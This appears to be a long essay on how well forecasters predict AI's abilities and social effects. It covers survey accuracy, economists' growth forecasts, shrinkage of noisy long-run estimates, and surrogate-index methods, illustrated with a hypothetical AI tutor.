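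Forecasters who have taken all the available evidence into account should not be able to predict whether their next revision will be up or down. A single upward revision is consistent with this, since 2026 brought new evidence. If the averages keep rising every nine months, that will suggest panellists are reacting too slowly.

The scale measures only the size of AI's impact. A Level 9 technology could be beneficial or disastrous, so an answer on this scale falls well short of an impact score. It is also unclear who would decide in 2040 which level AI had reached. How such questions are worded and summarised can also cause disputes. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected to how the institute presented a different LEAP question.

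LEAP's narrower questions offer some early evidence of accuracy. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that the set had 15 problems, so the model had solved five. In the spring 2026 survey, panellists forecast how long the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Eighteen days into the survey, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

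Early evidence like this exaggerates how often forecasters underestimate AI. A forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong within a week, but a forecast of fast progress can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Grading a panel before most of its deadlines have passed will therefore turn up too many underestimates, even if the panel really is underestimating AI, as the XPT participants did.

### Two famous mathematical problems

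In August and September 2025, LEAP surveyed 277 experts for *Wave 2* (2025) and asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median expert said 60%. A quarter said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

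OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by one of the company's unreleased systems that the equations describing the motion of fluids can break down. Whether they could had been an open question for about 90 years. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. The Millennium Prizes for both problems were still unclaimed in early December, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes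 remain unclaimed* (2026).

Under the Brier score, 60% for something that happens earns 0.16, which is respectable. The experts in the top quarter earned 0.04 or better, and those in the bottom quarter 0.49 or worse. But the score ignores how early the event came. Suppose the median expert had thought a solution equally likely in each of the 15 years. By the formula for repeated risks, a 60% chance over 15 years implies a yearly chance of

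1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

On that reading, the expert would have given what happened about a 6% chance, or less if they expected most of the progress to come later. The difference would have mattered a great deal to a ministry planning mathematics teaching for the 2030s.

People much closer to the event did no better. On 1 September, OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In mid-November, more than two months after the Navier-Stokes result, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled was 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

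The Metaculus figure may overstate the error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many users do not update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that computer programs now forecast short-run questions about as well as professional forecasters, but Claude did no better here, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

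Within a week of the proof, the price on a betting market implied a more than 50% chance, up from 5%, that somebody would resolve another of the problems, P versus NP, before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

### From abilities to effects

All these surprises concern what AI can do. Few studies have asked the same people to forecast both AI's abilities and its effects, so it is harder to say whether forecasters are better or worse at predicting the effects. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its monthly newsletter, and asked them to forecast both for the end of 2025. The table gives selected results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The first five rows are tests of ability.

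| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
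| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of AI ability were good, except the one for cybersecurity. They covered only a year, and the forecasters expected faster progress than most people did. Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

The survey's forecasters did poorly on both questions about the wider world. Revenue was nearly double what they forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion, still below actual revenue. Forecasters probably did worse on these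 questions partly because they had less good data on real-world effects from which to extend a trend.

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later, which is similar to the XPT's finding about long-range views.

Public predictions by well-known people have often put AI's effects too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 such predictions and had settled five by September. The one that came true was about an ability, winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include two predictions about effects, that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one about ability, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are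 probably more extreme than most.

### What economists expect

The most detailed long-range forecasts of AI's social effects come from economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast American economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050. They made one set of forecasts for the world as they expected it, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks.

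The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet the median economist expected economic growth of 2.5% a year in both periods, close to the current rate. Their written reasons help explain why they did not expect faster growth: electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they were widely used, an ageing population and trade wars may hold growth back, and power stations and data centres take years to build.

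Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 if it happened. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the American economy would then be 25% larger in 2050 than with growth of 2.5% a year. The economists' 80% range for growth under the rapid scenario was 1% to 7% a year. In that scenario, they also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of the fall, or 10 million lost jobs. The figure for jobs lost to AI is an impact forecast, but most of the others are state forecasts, which include everything else that will happen to the economy by 2050.

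Karger and colleagues then asked why experts disagree. Two economists' overall forecasts can differ because they expect different things to follow from rapid AI progress, or because they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose both give it a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 2% in that case and the other 7%. If they agree about everything else, their average growth forecasts will differ by 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 percentage points. If instead both expect 3.5% growth with rapid progress and 2.5% without it, but one gives it a 5% chance and the other 25%, their forecasts will differ by only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. In the survey, most of the disagreement about the long run came from different expectations about the effects of rapid progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters broadly agree about the economics and differ over how capable AI will become.

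If Karger and colleagues are right, better forecasts of AI's abilities would not resolve most of the disagreement. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity also differ widely. The study reviews three sets of estimates for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They come from Daron Acemoglu; Filippucci, Gal and Schief; and Aghion and Bunel. The table's last column compounds each yearly figure over ten years.

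| Estimate | Percentage points added to growth each year | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 | 5.1% to 13.8% |

The highest figure is about 20 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can profitably take over and how quickly firms will adopt it.

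Measured effects don't yet show which estimate is closest. One American study that Karger and colleagues review found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. A third study found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable. Any effect on the whole economy is still hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

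### Whether errors about ability become errors about effects

Slow adoption should reduce the consequences of a wrong forecast about AI's abilities, at least for a while. Suppose forecasters expected an AI tutor as good as a human one to appear in 2035, and it appears in 2027. If another 5% of all schools adopt it each year, 65% will have it by 2040 instead of the expected 25%, an error of 40 percentage points. If only 2.5% adopt it each year, the error is 20 points (32.5% instead of 12.5%), though the true share is still 2.6 times the forecast. At the faster pace, every school would have the tutor by 2055 whether it appeared in 2027 or 2035. The forecast for schools would then be correct, but many adults would have had the tutor as children when forecasters had expected them not to.

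The evidence so far is mixed on the idea that adoption softens surprises. The small and disputed effects on employment fit it, but AI companies' revenue does not, because it exceeded the forecasts of people who had predicted the year's technical progress fairly well. The economists' forecasts for 2030 and an XPT question about labour force participation in rich countries that resolves the same year will be better tests.

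Adoption also affects only the size and timing of an effect, not whether AI makes people better or worse at something, which is what the ministry most needs to know. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI would change Americans' abilities over the next 20 years. About 73% of experts expected people to become better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. On making difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected improvement, while the public was split between those expecting improvement (37%) and decline (39%). Roughly two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters.

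## Predicting the effect of an action, and how fast the error grows

LEAP's question about Americans' abilities concerned AI as a whole. An impact score for a single deployment needs a narrower forecast, such as how much better or worse pupils will reason at 35 because their ministry gave them a particular AI tutor. Most of the evidence on how well people make such forecasts comes from randomised trials. Researchers decide by lottery who gets a programme, so that those who get it are comparable to those who don't. They can then estimate the programme's effect by comparing the two groups, and score people's forecasts against it.

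### Forecasting the results of trials

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers collect forecasts of what their studies will find. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects on the site, which had drawn 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which programmes would have larger effects.

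The overestimates can be large. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) describes a study in which behavioural scientists expected text messages to raise vaccination rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The actual average was 2.1 points. The paper also covers forecasts of trials of "nudges" (small changes to how a choice is presented). Scientists who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, and novices overestimated them by about 1.4 points more.

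Averaging people's forecasts makes them much more accurate. In an earlier study, *Predicting experimental results*, 208 academics forecast how hard people would work under 15 incentives. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results (1 would be perfect) and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics forecast more accurately than other people, but that expertise in a study's field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which Vivalt attributes to some people being overconfident about everything. Each person still did slightly better on the questions they felt surer about. Vivalt advises funders and policymakers to collect forecasts but cut the predicted effects by about half. A ministry whose advisers expect an AI tutor to raise test scores by six points would then plan on about three.

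Language models can now make these forecasts too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans of trials whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and result, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting no effect and 0.035 for forecasting the average effect in the other papers.

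The model's forecasts also needed much less correction than people's. When its forecast was higher by 1, the actual effect was higher by 0.86 on average. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges were about the right width, containing between 75% and 83% of the results. Some results may have leaked into the training data, but the models still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best.

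The sample includes trials of AI tools, such as a two-year school experiment with the AI tutor Khanmigo and a three-month experiment on drafting patents. Both are much shorter than the 25 years that interest the education ministry. The models also worked from detailed plans that named the treatment, the participants and the outcome, and they tended to do better when the plans were longer.

### Effects after five years or more

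*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024) tested forecasts over longer periods, collecting 25,980 of them from 511 participants, who predicted the short-run and long-run effects in seven trials that had followed people for at least five years. For the long-run forecasts, participants saw a trial's early results, typically from its second year, and predicted the results for a year between the fifth and the tenth. Predicting year ten from year two is in effect an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could score it within months because the trials were already under way.

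Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. According to Bernard's progress report on Manifund, the forecasters beat the academics on a logarithmic score, which takes account of the whole range of effects a person thought possible, but the two groups' central forecasts did not differ significantly in their distance from the result. So the forecasters were better at judging how wrong they might be. All three groups were overconfident.

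Neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants extra information about good forecasting practice, the programme or the local setting, and found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy. A ministry may therefore not get better long-run forecasts by briefing its experts more thoroughly. In the study of language models, forecasts were better for trials with longer plans, but plan length was not randomly assigned, and those trials may have been easier to forecast.

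Long-run effects are hard to forecast partly because they can change over time. Vivalt helped run an American trial that paid people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year but no significant difference after that, while the fall in their employment kept growing until near the end. A forecast extrapolated from the first year would have been too optimistic about both.

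### How far an AI deployment resembles a trial

The payments in that trial stayed the same for three years, but a developer may update an AI tutor every few months. The tutor a six-year-old starts with may therefore have little in common with the one the same child uses at 16. Forecasting the effect of the whole deployment requires forecasting the later versions too.

Pupils also keep using the tutor for years, whereas a cash grant or a course of deworming pills is over quickly. Tran et al. (2024) argue in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that this difference matters for prediction. The later effects of a one-off treatment may show up in early measurements, but a continual treatment, such as a regular medicine or a change to an online platform, keeps adding new effects after those measurements end.

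A prediction based on a small trial can also fail when many more people use the system. Suppose a trial gives the tutor to 1,000 pupils, and more of them win university places than in the comparison group. If the number of places is fixed, giving the tutor to every pupil in the country cannot raise the share who get one. The trial's result would be correct, but only while few pupils have the tutor.

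Finally, the world around the tutor will change. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) analyses the assumptions needed to apply an effect measured in the past to a later population. A central difficulty is that the conditions that make an effect larger or smaller also change over time. A tutor that teaches essay writing might raise earnings in 2027 but not in 2045 if employers have stopped paying for essay writing.

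The accuracy that forecasters achieve in trials is therefore probably close to the best anyone could achieve for an AI deployment. The forecasts may still be useful if the ministry discounts them by the right amount.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is a way to calculate that discount. It pulls a noisy estimate towards a prior expectation, which is what somebody would have believed about the effect before seeing the estimate. The simplest version has three ingredients:

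- The prior has a mean of zero, so good and bad effects are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence.
- The prior has a variance v, which is large if programmes of this kind often have big effects.
- The estimate for t years ahead has a noise variance n(t), which is large if such estimates often miss by a lot.

If the estimate is unbiased and both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the best guess is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by its precision. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so the prior mean gets a weight of 1/v and the estimate gets 1/n(t):

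best guess = (0 × 1/v + estimate × 1/n(t)) ÷ (1/v + 1/n(t))

Multiplying top and bottom by v × n(t) gives

best guess = estimate × v / (v + n(t))

Suppose v is 1 and the estimated effect is +10. If n is also 1, the best guess is 10 × 1/2 = +5. If n is 9, the best guess is 10 × 1/10 = +1.

This correction can change which project looks better. With v still at 1, suppose one project has an estimated effect of +3 next year with a noise variance of 0.5, and another has an estimated effect of +10 in 25 years with a noise variance of 9. The best guesses are +2 and +1, so the project with the smaller estimate is the better choice. The correction matters especially to an official who picks the highest of many noisy estimates, because noise has probably pushed that estimate up.

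The effect can still be large when the best guess is near zero. The variance remaining after combining the two sources is v × n(t) / (v + n(t)), which is 0.9 in the example where n is 9. That is only slightly less than the prior's variance of 1, so the ministry would know little more about the effect than before it saw the estimate.

Halving people's forecasts, as Vivalt advises, gives the same result as setting n equal to v in the formula. But part of that cut corrects for optimism, which biases forecasts in one direction. The formula corrects only for noise, so any known bias has to be subtracted first.

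### How fast the noise grows

Using the formula for distant effects requires knowing n(t). Bernard estimated it in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, using eight trials of programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. A statistical method called a surrogate index predicted each trial's later results from its earlier ones, at horizons of one to 20 years. Bernard corrected the predictions for their average bias and treated the remaining squared error as noise.

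Bernard compared predictions of the same result made at different times. For example, a prediction of deworming's effect on income in year ten has a horizon of eight years if it uses data from year two, and four years if it uses data from year six. Comparing horizons across different results could mislead, because the long-range questions might happen to be easier.

In this comparison, the noise variance grew by 0.0009 a year, in units of squared standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no growth. When Bernard pooled all the predictions without matching them by question, the figure was 0.0026. He set the prior variance v to 0.054, the variance of the true long-run effects across the trials.

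The table shows how much weight an estimate deserves at each rate. The last column comes from Rethink Priorities, and the weights at 25 years follow from the formula.

| Growth of noise | Added each year | Weight after 25 years | Years until the weight is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, central estimate | 0.0009 | 71% | 561 |
| Same question, upper limit | 0.0031 | 41% | 158 |
| Pooled, central estimate | 0.0026 | 45% | 187 |
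| Pooled, upper limit | 0.0058 | 27% | 84 |

If these rates applied to the AI tutor, an estimated gain of 800 a year in earnings at a 25-year horizon would shrink to about 570 on the most favourable row and about 220 on the least favourable. On this evidence, a 25-year estimate is of some use, but anyone who takes it at face value will expect too large an effect.

The true weights are probably lower. Bernard assumed that a prediction with a horizon of zero has no error, so the table leaves out any noise present from the start. Trials that get a long follow-up may also be the ones whose early effects were large and likely to last, which would make them easier to predict. The predictions were also statistical, concerned fixed programmes, and used detailed early results for the same people.

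There are no data beyond 20 years, and Bernard calls it a "heroic assumption" that noise keeps growing linearly. The weight would fall to 10% after 68 years if noise grew in proportion to t^1.5, and after 13,276 years if it grew in proportion to t^(2/3). He concludes that estimates of far-future effects should count for less in an overall judgment than the more certain estimates of short-run effects.

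### Whether distant effects can guide a choice

Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. *When decay meets stakes* describes a disagreement in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* between the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that very long-run effects often matter most in judging a decision, and Vivalt and Bernard, who question whether anyone can forecast those effects. Vivalt and Bernard have a good case, since even experts could not consistently beat simple benchmarks when forecasting five to ten years ahead.

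*When decay meets stakes* replies that prioritising the long run can still be rational if the stakes grow with the time horizon, or if there is a small chance of enormous effects. It adds that people can slow the loss of accuracy by investing in finding and correcting errors, and can favour actions that look good under many different models.

Bernard's figures give this reply some support. If an action has an estimated effect of +1 in every future year, then on his central estimate the shrunken values add up to about 21 over the first 25 years and about 172 over the first 1,000. The total keeps rising as more years are added, because the many later years each contribute a little. But if noise grows in proportion to t^1.5, the values for all future years add up to only about 37. Twenty years of data are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

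A fixed prior is also hard to reconcile with growing stakes. A prior variance v of 0.054 implies that very large effects almost never happen, so anyone who finds such effects believable at long horizons should use a larger v. Trial data can't settle whether v should grow or shrink with the horizon. Bernard accepts that it might grow, and if it grew as fast as the noise, the weight on the estimate would never fall. A reader who commented on the report argued that v should shrink, giving distant estimates even less weight, because an action can probably change much more in 10 years than in 10 million.

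Greaves raises a more basic difficulty in *Cluelessness* (2016), where she distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. Helping somebody across a road might change who is born centuries later, but we have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one, so we can reasonably treat the possibilities as cancelling out. In other cases, we have systematic reasons to expect both good and bad results, and no agreed way to weigh them. For instance, saving children's lives affects the size of later populations, which could help or harm future people in several ways.

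The AI tutor seems to be a case of the second kind. Pupils might reason better as adults because they had a patient teacher who was always available, or worse because they seldom had to struggle with a problem alone. Bernard defends a prior mean of zero partly with the principle of indifference, which treats good and bad effects as equally likely when nothing favours either. If Greaves is right, that principle does not apply to cases like this one, and there may be no single prior or noise level that a reasonable person has to accept.

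The choice of prior can change whether an action looks beneficial or harmful. If the estimated effect is +10 and the noise variance is 9, a prior with mean zero and variance v = 1 gives a best guess of +1. Raising v to 9 makes it +5. Keeping v at 1 but moving the prior mean to −2 gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the action looks harmful.

Past programmes can supply a prior, as the eight trials did for Bernard. This works well for another deworming campaign, but somebody has to judge whether an AI tutor belongs with earlier teaching programmes, with smartphones or with neither. A ministry that cannot decide could try every prior it finds reasonable and check whether the resulting estimates are similar. If the noise variance were 0.1 instead of 9, moving the prior mean from zero to −2 would change the best guess only from +9.1 to +8.9. The estimates might be that close for next year's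 test scores, but this is much less likely for adult reasoning 25 years from now.

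## Estimating long-run effects from short experiments

An education ministry deciding whether to buy an AI tutor can't wait to see what its pupils earn at 35. It could instead run a one-year experiment, measure proxies such as test scores, and use them to estimate later earnings. The standard tool for this is the surrogate index. Bernard's estimates of how fast noise grows also rely on long-run predictions made with this tool. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain how to build one and when it gives the right answer.

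### How the surrogate index works

The method joins two sets of data. One is a historical record of people whose short-run measures and long-run outcomes are both known, such as 35-year-olds whose school test scores and current earnings are on file. The other is a new experiment in which some pupils get the tutor and others do not. The steps are:

1. From the historical data, learn a formula that predicts earnings at 35 from test scores and from background facts such as parents' income.
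2. Run the experiment for a year and record the same test scores and background facts.
3. Use the formula to predict the earnings at 35 of every pupil in the experiment. This prediction is the pupil's surrogate index.
4. Subtract the average prediction for pupils without the tutor from the average for pupils with it.

Write S for the short-run measures, X for the background facts and Y for earnings at 35. Then

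index(S, X) = average Y in the historical data among people with the same S and X

estimated effect = average index with the tutor − average index without it

If the formula is a weighted sum of two test scores, the calculation is simpler still:

estimated effect = b₁ × (effect on test 1) + b₂ × (effect on test 2)

Each b is the extra yearly earnings associated with one more point on that test in the historical data. Suppose one more point was associated with $60 a year in mathematics and $40 a year in reading. If the tutor raises mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect is 60 × 5 + 40 × 3 = $420 a year. Because the weights come from the data, the ministry doesn't have to judge how much a point in mathematics is worth compared with a point in reading.

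The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. The first is random assignment, which means that a lottery, or something as good as one, decides which pupils get the tutor. The second, called surrogacy, is that the tutor affects earnings only through the proxies. Once researchers know a pupil's test scores and background, learning whether the pupil had the tutor would not change their prediction of later earnings. The third, comparability, is that the old relationship between test scores and earnings still holds for the pupils in the experiment.

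Surrogacy can fail even if the tutor affects earnings only by raising test scores. Suppose determination, which nobody measures, raises both scores and earnings. Statisticians call a hidden common cause like this a confounder. A pupil who scored 70 with the tutor's help is probably less determined than one who scored 70 without it, so their expected earnings differ even though their scores are the same. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem.

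The ministry can't use its two data sets to test whether surrogacy and comparability hold. The historical data include nobody who used the tutor, and earnings at 35 aren't known for anyone in the experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications in this situation. They also prove that, without assuming surrogacy, the data are consistent with an effect of any size in either direction if the outcome can take any value.

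### Which assumptions an AI deployment breaks

The ministry can satisfy the first assumption by drawing lots. The surrogacy assumption is most likely to fail, partly because a tutor could affect adult life in many ways that school tests miss. Athey and colleagues mention a similar worry about class size, which may affect earnings through social and emotional skills that standardised tests do not fully capture.

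Surrogacy also fails because pupils keep using the tutor after the experiment ends. Tran et al. show that the surrogate index then captures only the effects of treatment given before researchers measure the proxies. A one-year experiment would therefore estimate the effect of one year with the tutor followed by ordinary schooling.

Comparability is doubtful too. Today's 35-year-olds were at school in the 2000s, before pupils could ask a chatbot for help. At that time, a good essay written at home was fairly strong evidence that the pupil could write, but it may be much weaker evidence now.

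Historical data can also lead us to attribute the effects of later events to a proxy. Suppose pupils with high scores at age 10 used to win places at better secondary schools, which then raised their earnings. The formula would attribute the whole gain to the scores. If the tutor raises everyone's scores but the number of places stays the same, the predicted gain will be too large. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes this bias, which exaggerates both good and bad effects.

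### The surrogate paradox

The most serious error is getting the direction of the effect wrong. This happens in a surrogate paradox, where an action improves the proxy but worsens the outcome it stands for.

Suppose the AI tutor raises the share of homework that pupils complete by 10 percentage points. In the historical data, each additional point was associated with an extra $50 a year in adult earnings, so the surrogate index predicts a gain of $500 a year. But the pupils complete more homework partly because the tutor does the difficult steps, so they get less practice solving problems alone. If this reduces their adult earnings by $800 a year and no proxy measures the lost practice, the true effect is $500 − $800 = −$300 a year. A larger experiment would make the ministry more confident in the $500 prediction without correcting the error.

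Another proxy might reveal the problem. Suppose the ministry also gives pupils an exam without the tutor, and their scores fall by 8 points. If each point is worth $100 a year, the index becomes 500 − 800 = −$300, which is correct. Athey and colleagues recommend combining several proxies for this reason. Their example is a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks but no sales. Time spent on the seller's website would help distinguish it from one that interests people in the product. But somebody has to think of the right proxy in advance, and the historical data must include it.

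A paradox can arise without any loss of skill, because an action affects different people differently. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes a streaming service that makes a change loyal subscribers love and wavering subscribers slightly dislike. Total viewing rises because the loyal subscribers watch much more, but they were going to stay anyway. Some of the wavering subscribers cancel, leaving the service with fewer subscribers. A tutor could have a similar effect if keen pupils used it heavily while struggling pupils gave up.

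### Evidence from online platforms

Online companies have more experience with this problem than anyone else. The large ones each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Most experiments last two weeks or less, but the companies care about what users will do months later.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop for 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts thought that published research exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting to write about.

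The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. When Pinterest added badges to its product, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In an experiment on the amount of advertising at the internet radio service Pandora, the effects grew instead, and after a year they could be more than double those at two months. The sign stayed the same in both cases, but a company that judged the effect of extra advertising after two months would have badly underestimated it.

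According to the experts, reversals are more common with changes to content quality, aggressive efforts to make money from game players, and pricing. In a test of content quality, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that hold back low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The biggest effects came from switching off the rules against clickbait and against pages built to show advertisements.

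YouTube saw an early loss turn into a gain when it made "trashy" or tabloid-style videos less prominent. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook stopped sending its less relevant notifications, people similarly spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

In all three cases, something attracted people at first but put them off over time. Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a language model or its standing instructions, though none of the workshop's public examples involves a chatbot. An AI tutor that hands over answers quickly could easily please pupils in the first month and disappoint them in the second year.

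The most systematic test, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used 200 past experiments on Netflix's recommendations, which together had tried 1,098 variants. It compared the conclusions from a surrogate index built on the first 14 days of data with those from the actual results after 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time, and no change that the index supported turned out to be significantly harmful.

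That figure overstates how well the index finds improvements. About four in five of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so much of the agreement was on changes with no clear effect. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% were significantly beneficial at 63 days, but it found only 65% of all the significantly beneficial changes. The predicted outcome was also average daily behaviour over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up more than a fifth of it.

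Zhang and colleagues calculate that if Netflix's two-week tests miss a third of its good ideas, running about 53% more of them would make up for the loss. The company could run up to four times as many tests if each took two weeks instead of two months. But an education ministry choosing one AI tutor for a whole country can't make up for a mistake by running more experiments.

Short-term data also predicted long-term results well enough to guide a newspaper's subscription discounts. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) studied about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, some of whom got an eight-week discount. They used six months of payments and reading habits to predict long-term revenue, then used those predictions to choose which subscribers should get future discounts. The resulting plan did about as well as one based on the revenue the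 newspaper eventually received. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from using the predictions, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power. The discount also ended well before the six months were up, so this was a much easier case than a product that people keep using.

The platform evidence suggests that short experiments usually get the direction of a long-run effect right, but "long-run" here means a few months, or about two years at most. The outcomes are also commercial, such as how often people visit and how much they spend, and a chatbot that made its users dependent on it might do very well on them. So the rarity of reversals in the platforms' data is weak evidence that a product people like this month will be good for them in 25 years.

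Even for commercial outcomes, the evidence is less complete than it looks. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, and they are especially quick to stop those that are going badly, so the experiments that run for a year are not representative. Sigerson and colleagues accept that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, so the view that reversals are rare rests largely on the experts' experience.

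### Trials that followed people for years

Social programmes provide fewer tests, but over longer periods and with outcomes closer to those a ministry cares about. Athey and colleagues tried their method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed participants for nine years, over which the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the later results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using historical data on 13,725 people from three other parts of California.

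The table compares two ways of estimating the nine-year effect. One assumes the average effect so far will continue, and the other uses the surrogate index. The figures are in percentage points, and the correct value is 6.4.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

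With a year and a half of data, the index was nearly right, while the simple extrapolation gave almost twice the true figure. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could get, which produced a large early effect that later shrank. The index accounted for this because it used historical data on how strongly early employment usually predicted later employment.

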